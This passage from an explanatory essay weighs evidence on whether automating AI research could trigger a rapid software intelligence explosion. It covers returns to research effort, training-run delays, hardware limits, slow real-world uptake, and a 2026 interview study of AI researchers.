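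The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that the growth would have to continue over a very long range, and that defenders of the hypothesis have offered too little evidence that it would. The comparison with Turing is weak because it covers only the range of human ability, and because Turing worked when the easiest ideas in computing were still undiscovered. Thorstad adds that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up the rest, that computers run into physical limits, and that abilities tend to rise more slowly than the computing power behind them.

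His point about ideas draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, r was well above 1. Over about four decades, density doubled some 20 times, a millionfold improvement, while research effort doubled just over four times, so r averaged nearly 5. (Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the value for labour alone would be lower.) Chip-making did not explode, because people still had to do the research. For the American economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of only about 0.3. High returns can evidently last a long time in one technology, but AI software may resemble the economy more than it resembles chips.

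The range over which returns must stay high depends on the forecast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, when software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. At today's pace, those doublings would take a little over three years. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires a much shorter range than Chalmers had in mind. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows at what point.

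The harder question is what a 370-fold gain in efficiency would mean. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. If efficiency only makes more copies of the same model, a laboratory may run out of ideas that the model can find. Thorstad's observation that ability rises slowly with computing power applies here, although how slowly depends partly on the scale used to measure ability, as with chess ratings. Chan and colleagues suspect that greater ability may count for more than greater numbers, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, but nobody has measured whether it does.

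Training data could also shorten the range. Chan and colleagues cite research projecting that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI research is partly of this kind. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes months.

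In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic (S-shaped) curve to lists of milestones since the Big Bang, and preferred the logistic. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on. He later argued in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the start of an S-curve. This is probably right for any physical quantity, but it can't be used to predict dates unless the height of the ceiling is known, and that can't be worked out from lists of milestones.

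### The length of the loop

Training runs can take three months or more. At ten times the current pace, software would double in efficiency every two weeks. If improvements reached the AI researchers only through newly trained models, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last to sustain that pace. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much waiting for training runs would slow progress.

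Developers have two ways round the delay. They can keep improving an existing model after its main training, as they already do, and they can use more efficient software to shorten the main training. With software 370 times as efficient, a 90-day run would take about six hours, but the model would be no more capable. A laboratory that wants a better model has to use some of the saving for more training. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their proposal, each generation of AI makes the next one faster to train, so progress could accelerate considerably before generation times reached their minimum.

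Hardware takes far longer, since factories take years to build. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, said shortages of parts such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could develop. "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. The premise of a short loop is therefore most plausible for software, which makes the argument depend even more on whether software can improve much without extra computers.

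### From the laboratory to the world

Even if a laboratory improved its AI models ten times as fast, the world outside it would not necessarily change much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat explosions in technology and industry separately from the explosion in intelligence. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, designing it instantly shortens the wait from ten years to eight. Better designs might fail less often, and better simulations might replace some of the tests, but patients would still need time to recover or fall ill. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even generally superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress.

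Some fields have few such delays. Software attacks and defences can both proceed as fast as AI can work, though organisations may be slow to install the defences. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must make a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. So the first break outside the laboratory could well be an increase in danger, long before faster research raises economic growth.

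If companies keep models that can do AI research to themselves, progress that seems smooth to their own staff could look like a sudden break to outsiders. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Many reasoned that a release would help competitors, or that scarce computing power would be more valuable in research. Others thought that companies would need the revenue from a release.

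Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would come next and when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the laboratories. Even so, 20 of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

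The interview sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, a year before METR examined Anthropic's data. They show that people close to the work take the loop seriously, but their shared expectation is weak evidence about the size of r.

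### Where the physical comparisons help

Human population growth is the closest analogy to a material one in Hesse's sense. In Kremer's explanation, more people find more ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow further. With AI, software would take the place of people in this loop, but the cause is otherwise much the same. Population growth accelerated for a long time, which is some evidence that such a loop can outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. But the loop broke when people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, which counts against assuming that high returns will last. The corresponding choice for an AI company is whether to use its computing power for research or sell it to customers.

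The evidence about sudden abilities comes from AI models themselves, so it does not depend on an analogy with water or iron. If most of the speed-up from automating research comes from the last few tasks, and a model can suddenly learn to do one of them, then research could speed up suddenly too. This would happen only if the missing ability were the last serious obstacle, and the jumps that researchers have traced so far involve much simpler skills.

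The comparison with a nuclear reactor helps explain how long the AI feedback loop takes. In a reactor, as in any system with a slow branch and a fast one, the slow branch can set the pace until the fast branch sustains itself. But reactor physics does not show how fast AI software improves or how much of the loop has to wait for chips. The equation for a system that has just lost its steady state supports a more limited point, that growth may look almost flat for a long time after the system crosses a threshold. Steady progress at a laboratory would therefore be equally compatible with later acceleration and with no acceleration.

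Earlier technologies such as electricity and the computer are better precedents for the step from the laboratory to the rest of the world than reactors, magnets or layers of heated liquid. Those physical systems have nothing that corresponds to a clinical trial, a building permit or a customer. Electricity and the computer took decades to change how most people worked.
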